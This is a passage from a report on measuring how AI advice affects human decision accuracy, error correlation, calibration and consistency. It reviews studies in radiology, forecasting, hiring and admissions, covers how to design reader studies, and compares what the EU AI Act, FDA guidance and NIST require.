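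The researchers also counted 86 findings from the unaided round on which at least five of the seven radiologists disagreed with the AI. The radiologists were right on 76 of them, so when most independent readers disagreed with this AI, they were usually right. The count doesn't show that they resisted bad advice, because they hadn't yet seen any. A majority view among readers who had all seen the AI's output would be weaker evidence, since the AI may have influenced every one of them.

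All seven radiologists read without AI first, and no group read twice without it, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The data also contain signs of occasion noise. The average radiologist changed their answer on 50 of the 336 images. Of those changes, 12.7 were away from the AI's answer, so following the AI cannot explain them, and only 6.0 of the 12.7 were corrections. Some of the 37.3 changes towards the AI's answer probably came from the same inconsistency.

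In the prostate study, readers saw the AI's output immediately after recording their own score, and they changed only about 35 of 600 scores, so agreement could hardly change. The ICC for their cancer-likelihood ratings rose slightly, from 0.756 to 0.779, and accuracy stayed about the same. The study therefore gives no sign that AI reduced noise or spread errors.

Ponsiglione and colleagues cite an earlier study of the same software in which kappa rose from 0.22 to 0.36. That study left time between the two readings, and its readers agreed much less to begin with. People who have just committed to an answer may also be reluctant to change it.

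Two other figures from the prostate study show how much the choice of index matters. Without AI, kappa was 0.74 for the highest PI-RADS score but only 0.19 for the middle score, so the overall kappa of 0.58 does not show how rarely readers agreed on which patients belonged in the middle. The paper also reports "intra-reader agreement" above 0.95, but this compares each reader's scores just before and just after seeing the AI. It measures how little the AI changed their minds and does not measure occasion noise.

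### How agreement can hide shared error

Hospitals and companies often pool several judgements to reduce error. Suppose *n* people estimate the same quantity without overall bias. Each person's errors have variance *s*², and any two people's errors have correlation *r*. Extending the two-source formula to *n* people with equal weights gives

error variance of the average = *s*² × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

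The shared part, *rs*², stays the same no matter how many people join the group. The rest, (1 − *r*)*s*², is the variance between people who judge the same case, and averaging divides it by *n*.

Suppose AI advice lowers each person's error variance from 100 to 64 but raises the correlation between their errors from 0.2 to 0.7. The variance between people falls from 80 to 19, so researchers measuring agreement would report a large improvement.

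| People in the average | Error variance without AI | Error variance with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 64 |
| 2 | 60 | 54 |
| 3 | 47 | 51 |
| 5 | 36 | 49 |
| Very many | 20 | 45 |

Each person's estimates improve with this AI, but the average of five people's estimates gets worse. An organisation in which one person decides each case would benefit from the AI, but a committee of three or more would do better to average its members' unaided estimates.

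Shared errors can also make a majority vote less accurate. If five readers are each right on 80% of scans and err independently, a majority vote is right on 94%. If all five copy the model in the invented example, they agree perfectly and are right on 85%. Real readers' errors overlap even without AI, so voting would help them less than it helps independent readers.

The formula also shows why disagreement is not valuable in itself. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) defines useful diversity as weakly correlated errors rather than spread among the estimates. Adding random noise to everyone's answers would increase the spread and lower the correlation, but it would make the average worse. AI advice does not necessarily increase shared error. If the AI corrects a misconception that people have in common, the shared error shrinks too.

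### Models that make the same mistakes

Having its members use different models can reduce a group's shared errors if the models err differently. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, Helm with 71 models and a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

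| Collection | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often on Helm and 7 points more often on HuggingFace. On Helm, a model whose accuracy was one standard deviation above average also agreed on wrong answers with a model of average accuracy about 5 points more often. Replacing weak models with strong ones from several companies may therefore bring less diversity than the number of companies suggests.

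Using random wrong answers as the baseline makes the finding look stronger than it is, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to anyone. Mistakes in the answer key could also exaggerate it. If the key is wrong, two accurate models will both give the true answer and the researchers will count this as a shared error, which would make accurate models in particular look more alike than they are.

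Correlated errors also make it less reliable to use one model to grade another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model used this way overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

Spiro found an average error correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasts, which leaves little to gain from averaging them. By the formula above, averaging even an unlimited number of such models would leave 77% of one model's error variance. Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. At 0.2, averaging ten people would leave only 28% of one person's error variance. This comparison probably overstates the difference, because surprising outcomes raise correlations on yes-or-no questions, and the human range comes from other research. *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) compared crowds of people and language models more directly.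 Aggregation raised people's performance score from 0.55 to 0.611 and the models' from 0.61 to 0.652, so the models gained less but still scored higher.

### Does AI advice narrow a crowd's forecasts?

*Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, explains that AI advice can make a crowd's average judgment worse even if everyone uses it sensibly. Each person has a good reason to use the AI's opinion, so it can count for too much in the average.

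Suppose five forecasters and a model all make independent errors, with a variance of 100 for each person and 64 for the model. Each person can minimize their own error variance by giving the model's forecast a weight of 0.61, which lowers the variance from 100 to 39. But if all five do this, the average of their forecasts also gives the model a weight of 0.61, and its error variance is 27, higher than the 20 they would get by averaging their unaided forecasts. The best weight for the model in the group's average is 0.24, which lowers the error variance to 15.

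The working paper's remedy is to collect forecasts before and after the advice, then move the average aided forecast towards or away from the average unaided one. In this example, moving it 61% of the way back to the unaided average gives the best result. In three laboratory experiments, the corrected average was at least as accurate as the aided crowd, the unaided crowd and the AI alone, and often more accurate.

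*AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) reports a direct test of whether AI advice makes a crowd's forecasts less accurate. In November 2023, 991 people forecast six quantities, such as a share index and the number of refugees reaching Europe by sea. Some used GPT-4-Turbo instructed to reason like an expert forecaster. Others used the same model with instructions that encouraged it to be overconfident and neglect past frequencies. A control group used a weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts. The table shows standardised errors, so lower is better.

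| | Control | Helpful assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Group median, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Individuals, without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Group median, without the Bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The researchers predicted that advice would make the group median less accurate. The planned analysis did not show this, and the biased assistant even appeared to help. That result depended on a question about Bitcoin's computing power, on which many participants seem to have confused two quantities. Without that question, the biased assistant still improved individual forecasts but nearly doubled the error of the median, a pattern the averaging formula shows can occur. The helpful assistant did not cause a similar increase in the median's error.

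The researchers dropped the question only after seeing the data, and a result that one question can reverse is weak evidence about forecasting in general. They conclude that the experiment shows no consistent loss of crowd accuracy. Most usefully, the results suggest that the quality of the shared advice matters. Forecasts can become more alike because an accurate assistant moves them towards the truth or because a biased one moves them towards the same mistake.

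Shared errors can also fall, as research in medical training shows. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments in which 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. In the first, the researchers randomly assigned novices to have AI assistance during training, the diagnostic task, both or neither. Assistance during training made individuals more accurate, but it left more shared errors than assistance during the task did, so pooling the novices' judgements helped less. In the second, novices who had used AI in earlier diagnostic work later did better without it and shared fewer errors. Beginners may start with many shared misconceptions, so an accurate AI would have more shared errors to correct among them than among experts.

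In *(De)Noise*, Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) measured both consistency and accuracy. They had 643 people estimate the prices of 30 New York apartments and then review their estimates. Seeing a model's estimate improved accuracy by about $97,000 more than simply reviewing the estimates one by one, and improved consistency between people by about $120,000 more. The researchers point out that following the same advice automatically makes people more consistent, so the gain in consistency alone would not have shown that the advice was good.

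They also tested a method that needs no correct prices. Software found pairs of apartments that a participant had ranked differently from how most people would, and asked the participant to look at them again. This improved accuracy by about $26,000 and consistency by about $24,000 more than simple review. It worked because the majority was usually right. The software's predictions of the majority view matched the true order of prices in 88.5% of pairs. In the other pairs, the method would push people towards a shared error, so it is risky for tasks that most people get wrong.

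Outside the laboratory, Spiro looked for signs that chatbots had influenced forecasters on Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the language models' forecasts, but movement towards the eventual outcome explained this. The variance of the crowd's forecasts across questions did not change detectably. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence as large as the one it estimated, so it is weak evidence that there was none. Metaculus forecasters are also more skilled than most people who consult a chatbot.

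### One model behind many decisions

Shared errors matter even when nobody averages the decisions. If many employers use similar models, they may all reject the same applicant. Kim and colleagues simulated this using real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top-ranked quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20% got none.

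Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, and random ranking is not a sensible goal. In another simulation, where each firm had limited places, firms hired the best candidates when they all used the latest models. These models made more similar errors than randomly chosen ones but were also more accurate. Using worse models to increase diversity can therefore lead to worse hires.

The simulations assume that firms follow the model's ranking, but a field experiment suggests that experienced staff may not. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They trained two models of similar accuracy on slightly different past data. The models gave 73% of applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score admissions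 officers saw.

When the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), which was not significantly different from zero. Officers apparently treated the score as one piece of information among many, so one model's arbitrary errors did not directly determine their decisions. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, and the data are compatible with an increase of up to about 1.1 percentage points, which would raise their chance of admission by roughly a quarter. Because every officer saw a score from one of the two models, the experiment cannot show whether having scores at all made their decisions more alike.

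## Designing a study that can estimate all three measures

The table lists what a study should record to estimate error correlation, calibration and decision variance together.

| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| A reference answer | Marking all the other answers |
| The model's answer and confidence, from the version people will see | The joint outcomes table and the model's calibration |
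| Unaided answers from several people, with confidence as a percentage | Opportunity, risk, phi, calibration and disagreement before advice |
| Aided answers from several people, with confidence as a percentage | The same measures after advice |
| Repeat answers from the same person on some cases | Occasion noise |
| Who answered, in what order and under which condition | Confidence intervals, and checks for practice and memory |

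Some experiments already collect much of the data needed. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made a prediction and rated their confidence, saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and then made a second prediction and confidence rating. The seven-point confidence scale is enough to calculate an AUC but not a calibration error.

### Asking the same person before and after advice

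As *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) explains, if someone gives only one answer and it matches the AI's, researchers can't tell whether they followed the AI or would have said the same anyway. Asking for answers before and after participants see the AI's, minutes apart, avoids this problem. But participants may then realize that researchers are tracking how often they follow advice, which could change how often they follow it.

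*Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), warns of two biases that can make the advice look more helpful than it is. People get extra time on each case when they answer again, and they may take less care over a first answer they expect to revise. The FDA suggests withholding the advice on a random share of cases and revealing this only after the first answer. Researchers could also ask for a second answer on those cases. If these second answers were right 1 percentage point more often than the first answers, then 1 point of any gain with advice would probably come from the second look.

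People's reluctance to change a first answer can instead make advice look less helpful. In *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues, 2018), three radiologists judged 500 breast ultrasound cases. Their average AUC for telling malignant from benign lesions was 0.75 unaided and 0.78 when they revised their answers after seeing the AI's. Four weeks later, when they saw the AI's output together with the images, it was 0.82. The AI alone scored 0.86.

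All three radiologists used the two procedures in the same order, so practice or memory of the cases may explain part of the difference. The paper's first listed affiliation is Koios Medical, the software's vendor. Even so, a study should show advice at the point where the real system will show it, because a result from one procedure may not apply to the other.

### Separate sessions or separate people

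If the real system shows its advice with the case, the same people can still judge every case with and without advice in a crossover design. In one session they read half the cases with advice and half without, and in the next they swap, so differences between the sessions cancel out. FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that people forget the cases. This gap adds occasion noise, because the two judgements are now weeks apart instead of minutes.

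Assigning cases to readers badly can make one of the measures impossible to estimate. In *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, 16 readers each received 30 of 480 prostate cases and read them with and without AI, four weeks apart. Since 16 × 30 = 480, each case apparently went to only one reader. The study could compare accuracy with and without AI, but it could not measure whether two readers would agree on the same case.

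Four weeks may not remove every effect of earlier exposure. People who have worked with a model may read differently even after they stop seeing its output, and *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) cites research showing that trust changes as people watch an algorithm perform. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (2026) recommends reporting how large this carryover could be before the conclusion would change. In the invented example, the display with reasons raised the reader's accuracy by 4 points, with a 95% margin of 1.9, so there would still be evidence of an improvement if practice accounted for up to about 2 of those points.

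Randomly assigning people to work either with or without advice avoids carryover, but differences between people add noise to the comparison. If readers' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two groups of ten readers has a margin of error of about 4.4 points from this variation alone, however many scans they read. Researchers also cannot see which answers the advice changed. This design suits large online experiments better than studies with a handful of specialists.

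Researchers can measure occasion noise by adding repeat readings to any of these designs. Barinov and colleagues had their radiologists reread 50 cases without AI after four weeks. The tau-b between each radiologist's two sets of scores was 0.53 to 0.60, only a little higher than the 0.42 to 0.55 between different radiologists. Much of the disagreement between radiologists may therefore have come from each one's own inconsistency. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, six radiologists read every chest X-ray twice without AI, in sessions a month apart, so its data can also be used to measure occasion noise.

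### Sampling people as well as cases

Radiologists use the term "multi-reader multi-case study" for a study in which several people judge many cases. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* explains that the results of such a study can apply to other patients and readers only if the samples of patients and readers are both representative and the analysis allows for variation in both. FDA notes that having every reader judge every case gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases. When that is too much work, researchers can divide the readers and cases into blocks, so that several people still judge each case.

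The usual mistake is to treat each judgement as an independent piece of evidence. Ten readers who judge the same 100 scans produce 1,000 judgements, but they all meet the same hard scans, and a weak reader is weak throughout. The variance of their average accuracy has three parts:

variance = reader variance / readers + case variance / cases + remaining variance / judgements

Suppose the readers average 80% accuracy, their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and two readers agree on 76% of scans. The variance of a single right-or-wrong result is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Of this, 0.0025 comes from differences between readers, 0.04 from differences between scans and 0.1175 from everything else.

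| Readers | Scans | Margin if judgements were independent | Margin allowing for readers and scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.5 points | 10.1 points |
| 10 | 100 | 2.5 points | 5.4 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.8 points | 3.4 points |
| 50 | 100 | 1.1 points | 4.3 points |

A study of one reader and 1,000 scans measures that reader's accuracy to within 2.5 points but provides little information about readers in general. With ten readers, no number of scans can bring the margin of error for readers' average accuracy below 3.1 points. Comparing the same readers with and without advice removes much of the variation between readers, but not the differences in how much the advice helps each one.

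Small panels are common. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, a systematic review, found a median of six readers per study, and 69% of the studies had fewer than ten.

Two of the standard methods for calculating the wider intervals, the Obuchowski–Rockette method and U-statistics, also work for yes-or-no outcomes such as sensitivity. For phi or calibration error, researchers can use a bootstrap that resamples both people and cases. Shi and colleagues did this for the accuracy of individual raters on 240 factual questions and got an interval from 36% to 60%. For committees shown candidate answers, they resampled only the questions and got an interval from 47% to 60%.

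Resampling only the people leaves out variation between cases. When Guo and colleagues tested their critical correlation, they resampled whole participants, which accounts for each person appearing in many human–AI pairs but not for the choice of images.

### How many cases a study needs

Opportunity is a share of cases, so its margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the opportunity and *n* is the number of cases. An opportunity of 6% has a margin of about 1.5 points with 1,000 cases and 4.7 points with 100. With 100 cases, an approximation better suited to small shares gives an interval from 2.8% to 12.5%, which is too wide to tell a useful partner from a nearly useless one. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take almost 2,200 cases. These figures apply to one particular reader.

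The reader's accuracy on the model's errors is harder to estimate because only the scans the model gets wrong count towards the sample. The model in the example gets 150 of the 1,000 scans wrong, so the reader's 40% accuracy on them has a margin of error of 7.8 percentage points. A model with 95% accuracy would get only 50 wrong, which would widen the margin to 13.6 points, so studies of more accurate models need more cases.

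Measuring the same reader on the same scans with both displays gives a more precise estimate of the change between them. Opportunity fell from 6% to 3% with the new display, and the margin of error for this drop is 1.1 points. If the two figures had come from separate sets of 1,000 scans, the margin would have been 1.8 points.

*Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) describes standalone software that calculates how many readers and cases a study needs to detect a given difference in a performance measure such as AUC. For phi, calibration error and noise, researchers can simulate the planned study many times with plausible values and check how wide the intervals are.

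Adding extra diseased cases makes a study more efficient when the disease is rare, but it changes the results. Suppose the opportunity is 10% on diseased scans and 5% on healthy ones. The overall opportunity would be 7.5% in a study where half the scans show disease, but about 5.3% in a clinic where 5% do. Researchers can correct for this difference by weighting the two groups. They cannot easily correct for readers who notice how common the disease is and start reporting it more often. FDA also advises against choosing which cases to add based on how the software performs on them.

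### Unequal panels and lost answers

Shi and colleagues describe two data-processing errors that initially distorted their comparisons. They had collected some human answers before building their rating platform, and these had no label for the type of assistance, so the software counted them as unassisted. On one set of factual questions, this gave unassisted committees an average of 7.26 answers per question, compared with about 3.15 for assisted ones. Larger committees vote more accurately, so the imbalance reversed the apparent effect of assistance.

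Such an effect is easy to underestimate. If raters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of seven 87%, a 9-point gap that comes only from the number of raters. Shi and colleagues addressed this by removing the older answers. Another solution is to draw the same number of answers at random for every question and condition.

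The other error came from the parser, the program that reads typed answers. Questions about cultural knowledge required four true-or-false judgements, and the parser accepted only the format "1: TRUE", silently dropping answers written as "1. TRUE". This removed 25.8% of answers in the unassisted condition but only 0.08% in the subtask condition, where the interface controlled the format. The missing answers accounted for most of the apparent advantage of subtasks on these questions.

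A more tolerant parser recovered 1,376 of 11,043 ratings. Researchers can prevent conditions from losing different shares of answers by using the same answer form in each one. They can detect such a difference by comparing the share of usable answers between conditions before looking at accuracy.

### Wrong reference answers

A wrong reference answer makes two correct answers look like a joint failure. If there are only two possible answers, it also makes two wrong answers look correct. Because the reader and the model are both right on most scans, wrong reference answers create far more false joint failures than they hide real ones.

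Shi and colleagues required at least 90% label accuracy for their datasets. If 10% of the labels in the running example were wrong at random, the number of recorded joint failures would rise from 90 to 155:

0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 740 = 155

Phi would rise from 0.42 to 0.54, although the reader and the model had not changed. The opportunity would rise only from 6% to 6.5%, because label errors mostly swap cases between opportunity and risk.

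Checking labels only where both team members appear wrong would find many cases where the label itself is wrong, but it would miss joint errors hidden by wrong labels. Researchers should therefore check a random sample of the other cases too. FDA advises that the clinicians who set the reference standard should not be readers in the study, and that intervals should account for disagreement among those clinicians where appropriate. Barinov and colleagues used biopsies for malignant lesions, and biopsies or a year of follow-up for benign ones, so their labels did not rely on another reader's opinion of the same image.

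### When some errors cost more than others

Accuracy, opportunity and phi weight all errors equally. Suppose the errors in the running example divide into missed disease and false alarms as follows, and that one miss does as much harm as five false alarms.

| | Missed disease | False alarms | All errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader, unaided | 40 | 160 | 200 | 360 |
| Model | 80 | 70 | 150 | 470 |
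| Reader with the new display | 60 | 100 | 160 | 400 |

The model makes the fewest errors, but the unaided reader has the lowest error total when misses and false alarms are weighted by severity. The display makes the reader more accurate but raises the weighted total, because it prevents 60 false alarms and adds 20 misses. It is worth using only if a miss is less than three times as bad as a false alarm. Researchers should set these weights before they see the results, since the weights can determine which team member looks better.

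*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to diagnose a team's losses. It measures everything in payoffs and requires an unaided answer to each case. The baseline is always following the better member, which here has a cost of 360. The benchmark is the result of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and picks the answer with the better expected payoff.

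If that decision-maker could always tell who was right, only the 90 joint errors would remain. If these were 30 misses and 60 false alarms, the total loss would be 210, so choosing well could reduce the loss by at most 150 from the baseline.

The actual reader followed the model on 100 of the 170 disputed scans. An ideal decision-maker limited to following it on 100 scans would leave ten false alarms uncorrected, for a cost of 220. Guo and colleagues call the difference between 220 and 210 the reliance loss, because it comes from following the model too often or too rarely. The difference between the reader's 400 and 220 is the discrimination loss, which comes from misreading the available information and following the model on the wrong scans. (This is a different use of "discrimination" from the one for confidence ratings.)

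Each loss is a share of the possible saving. Here the reliance loss is 7% and the discrimination loss is 120%. The second exceeds 100% because the team did worse than the baseline. Telling this reader to trust the model more would achieve little, because the reader needs help recognising which of the model's answers are wrong.

A benchmark that assumes the team always follows whichever member is right overstates what any team could achieve, because some errors can't be detected. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a more conservative benchmark. They group similar cases, find which member is better to follow in each group, and test the result on other data.

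They reanalysed three experiments:

- On fake hotel reviews, the benchmark was only slightly better than always following the AI. The task left almost no room for complementarity, however well people used the advice.
- On law-school admission questions, the original researchers suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it more often than was ideal, but this cost them little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.
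- On predictions of whether defendants would be arrested again, people who answered before seeing the advice had a smaller reliance loss than people who saw it from the start, but a slightly larger discrimination loss.

The method assumes that the final answer is either the person's or the AI's, so it does not fit numerical estimates, where people often choose a value between the two. It also cannot show whether a discrimination loss comes from people misjudging the AI or themselves.

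### Reporting the results

The table shows how a study might report the invented example. Suppose that nine more readers judged the same scans, that the ten readers' average accuracies match the original reader's, and that the original reader judged 200 scans twice in each condition. The model's accuracy is 85%.

| Measure | Unaided | With the new display | Change (95% margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
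| Accuracy | 80% | 84% | +4 points (±1.9) |
| Accuracy on the model's errors | 40% | 20% | −20 points (±6.4) |
| Accuracy on other scans | 87% | 95% | +8 points (±1.8) |
| Opportunity (here also the oracle gain) | 6% | 3% | −3 points (±1.1) |
| Risk | 11% | 4% | −7 points (±1.6) |
| Reader and model both wrong | 9% | 12% | +3 points (±1.1) |
| Phi | 0.42 | 0.73 | +0.31 (±0.06) |
| Calibration error | 5 points | 6.5 points | +1.5 points (±2.0) |
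| AUC of confidence | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 (±0.06) |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.137 | −0.023 (±0.02) |
| Cost, if a miss equals five false alarms | 360 | 400 | +40 (±56) |
| Two readers agree | 76% | 88% | +12 points |
| Two readers both wrong | 8% | 10% | +2 points |
| One reader gives the same answer twice | 84% | 92% | +8 points (±6) |

The margins are approximate and cover only the choice of scans, because every row except the two on pairs of readers describes one person. Calculating margins for those two rows would require each reader's individual answers. The loss of corrections is well established for this reader, but the rise in cost could be due to chance.

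When readers choose between two options, the share of scans that two readers both get wrong equals their average error rate minus half their rate of disagreement. This share is 20% − 12% = 8% when they read unaided and 16% − 6% = 10% when they use the display. With the display, the readers agree more often and make fewer errors overall, but they are both wrong on more of the scans.

### When no reference answer exists

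Researchers can still run a noise audit without reference answers. They can also count how often people agree with the model or switch to its answer, but they can't tell whether people were right to do so.

Disagreement also sets limits on accuracy. When two people give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. Readers who disagree on 24% of scans therefore have an average error rate of at least 12%, and an average confidence above 88% would prove that they were overconfident. Confidence below that limit can still be too high. The unaided reader's average confidence, for example, is 85%, which is 5 points too high. Similarly, the reader and the model disagree on 17% of scans, so the oracle gain cannot be more than 8.5 points.

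If reference answers are possible but expensive, researchers can start with the cases where the reader and the model disagree. With expert answers for those 170 scans, they could calculate the opportunity, the risk, the oracle gain and the difference in accuracy between the reader and the model. Phi and calibration error also depend on the 830 scans where the two agree, but researchers could get expert answers for a random sample of 200 of those and estimate the number of joint errors as 90, give or take about 36. The study would then need 370 expert answers instead of 1,000.

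Some questions, such as which of two replies is kinder, may have no correct answer. Researchers can still report how much people differ and how far advice changes their answers, but they have no basis for calling the differences errors.

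## What current standards and reporting rules ask for

Most AI rules require evidence about the model, but few require it about the people who use the model. The table compares ten laws, standards and guidelines. "Joint errors" are cases that the person and the model both get wrong.

| Text and status | Must the team be tested? | Unaided baseline? | Calibration? | Variance between users? | Joint errors? |
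|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 (binding, but postponed) | Not explicitly | No | No | No | No |
| Draft European standard on human oversight (voluntary) | One clause, on automation bias | Not in its headings | Not in its headings | Not in its headings | Not in its headings |
| US regulations for some radiology software (binding) | Must show that readers improve | Implied | No | No | No |
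| FDA reader-study guidance (advice) | Yes | Yes | No | Only in margins of error | No |
| FDA machine-learning principles (advice) | Yes, in general terms | No | No | No | No |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (voluntary) | Suggested | No | No | No | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 (voluntary) | No | No | No | No | No |
| DECIDE-AI (reporting guideline) | Covers AI in clinical use | If the study had one | No | Partly | Partly |
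| CONSORT-AI (reporting guideline) | If the trial gives AI output to clinicians | If the control group works unaided | No | No | Partly |
| STARD-AI (reporting guideline) | No | No | No | If the authors analysed it | No |

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The Digital Omnibus amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law.

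Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate enough for their purpose. Companies that put these systems on the market (providers) must state the system's accuracy and the metrics they used in the instructions for use. They don't have to report how accurate people are with or without the system. Article 9 requires providers to test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance, but lets them choose the metrics.

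Article 15 mentions users once, in requiring systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with people. It also requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which could one day include benchmarks for human–AI teams.

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

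Awareness is a weak requirement, because a reader who knows about automation bias from an on-screen warning might still catch only 30 of the model's 150 errors instead of 60. The duty also falls on the provider, but the bias appears among the staff of the organisation that uses the system. A provider's test on its own volunteers may not predict how those staff behave.

A stricter reading would rest on the word "effectively", since it is hard to know whether oversight is effective without testing it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a 2025 position paper, predicts that compliance tests will range from simple checklists to costly experiments. A checklist would confirm that an override button exists and that training covers automation bias. An experiment would give overseers cases that the system gets wrong and count how many they correct. Article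 14's purpose supports the second approach, but its text names no measure, baseline or sample size, so a provider can't tell what result would be good enough.

The Act's rule on remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, comes closest to addressing error correlation. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

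The protection from a second check depends on how far the two people's errors overlap. If each wrongly confirms 10% of false matches, both will confirm 1% when their errors are independent and 5.5% when their errors have a phi correlation of 0.5. Even when they verify separately, some overlap is likely because both check a match proposed by the same system. The Act does not require anyone to measure the overlap.

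### The European standards still in draft

Harmonised standards are meant to make such duties concrete. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes them as technical specifications that providers can use to help show that they comply. Using them is voluntary, but many providers will probably treat them as what the law requires in practice.

The draft on human oversight contains a clause headed "Testing for automation bias", according to the contents of the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, Germany's standards body. The clause is useful because a test for automation bias has to involve people using the system. The test also needs cases that the system gets wrong, and the most direct way to run it is to compare people's answers with and without the system's output. The clause could therefore lead providers to collect an unaided baseline and to measure people's accuracy on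 cases the model gets wrong.

The clause probably gives little detail on how to do so, because it shares a single page with the clause before it and the start of the next topic, which leaves little room for a full test protocol. Another clause, on biometric identification, concerns ways to keep the human reviewers independent, which addresses the overlap between their errors more directly than the Act does.

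The public enquiry on the draft ran until 7 October 2026, according to DIN. Comments might not change the first edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that, under a temporary measure, a standard can skip its final vote if the enquiry goes well, and the committee then deals with the comments in the next version. If this applies to the oversight draft, any baseline or measure it lacks might not be added until the second edition.

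A separate part of the framework, which DIN lists as a project begun on 4 August 2026, will deal with accuracy. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* summarises this part's scope as terminology, requirements and guidance for the accuracy of AI systems in any sector. A duty to report the team's accuracy next to the model's would fit here, but the stated scope covers only AI systems. A more specialised draft, DIN's *Evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems*, includes requirements for calculating metrics and for the technical resources used in an evaluation, but it is also about the system's performance.

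A human oversight guideline from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, offers practical recommendations until the harmonised standards are ready. A European Defence Agency document lists calibration among its measures of reliability, which is more than Article 15 requires, but the measure applies to the model's confidence rather than the team's.

### Where American rules test the team

The strongest binding duty to show a benefit to users applies to a narrow group of American medical devices. US regulations for several kinds of radiology software, including programs that mark suspicious areas on an image, require manufacturers to show that the device improves readers' performance. The regulation for image analysers also allows standalone tests and side-by-side comparisons where suitable, so not every device needs its own reader study. Software that only moves urgent scans up the queue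 comes under a different regulation, which requires evidence of effective triage.

The FDA's reader-study guidance explains how to produce this evidence, but it is advice, and manufacturers can propose another method.

If readers perform better with the model's help, that shows augmentation but not complementarity. The display in the invented example would count as an improvement, even though the reader using it is still less accurate than the model alone and catches half as many of the model's errors as before. But a study that follows the guidance collects almost all the data needed to reveal such problems. It has aided and unaided answers from several readers on the same cases, and the manufacturer has the model's answers. Reporting the joint outcomes table and how often two readers err together would take only a few more calculations.

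In 2021, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is to focus on the performance of the human–AI team rather than the model alone. This is the clearest official statement of the idea, but it has no legal force and does not specify what to measure.

### Voluntary frameworks and technical standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) criticises both this framework and Article 14 of the EU AI Act for calling for human oversight without examining how AI affects people's decisions.

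NIST's framework recommends that measures of accuracy take human–AI teaming into account. An appendix warns that a person and an AI system together can be more biased than either alone, and adds that a well-organised team can achieve complementarity. Morey and colleagues' criticism is therefore a little unfair to NIST, but they are right that this guidance falls well short of a test. An organisation could follow the framework carefully without measuring how its staff perform when the AI is wrong.

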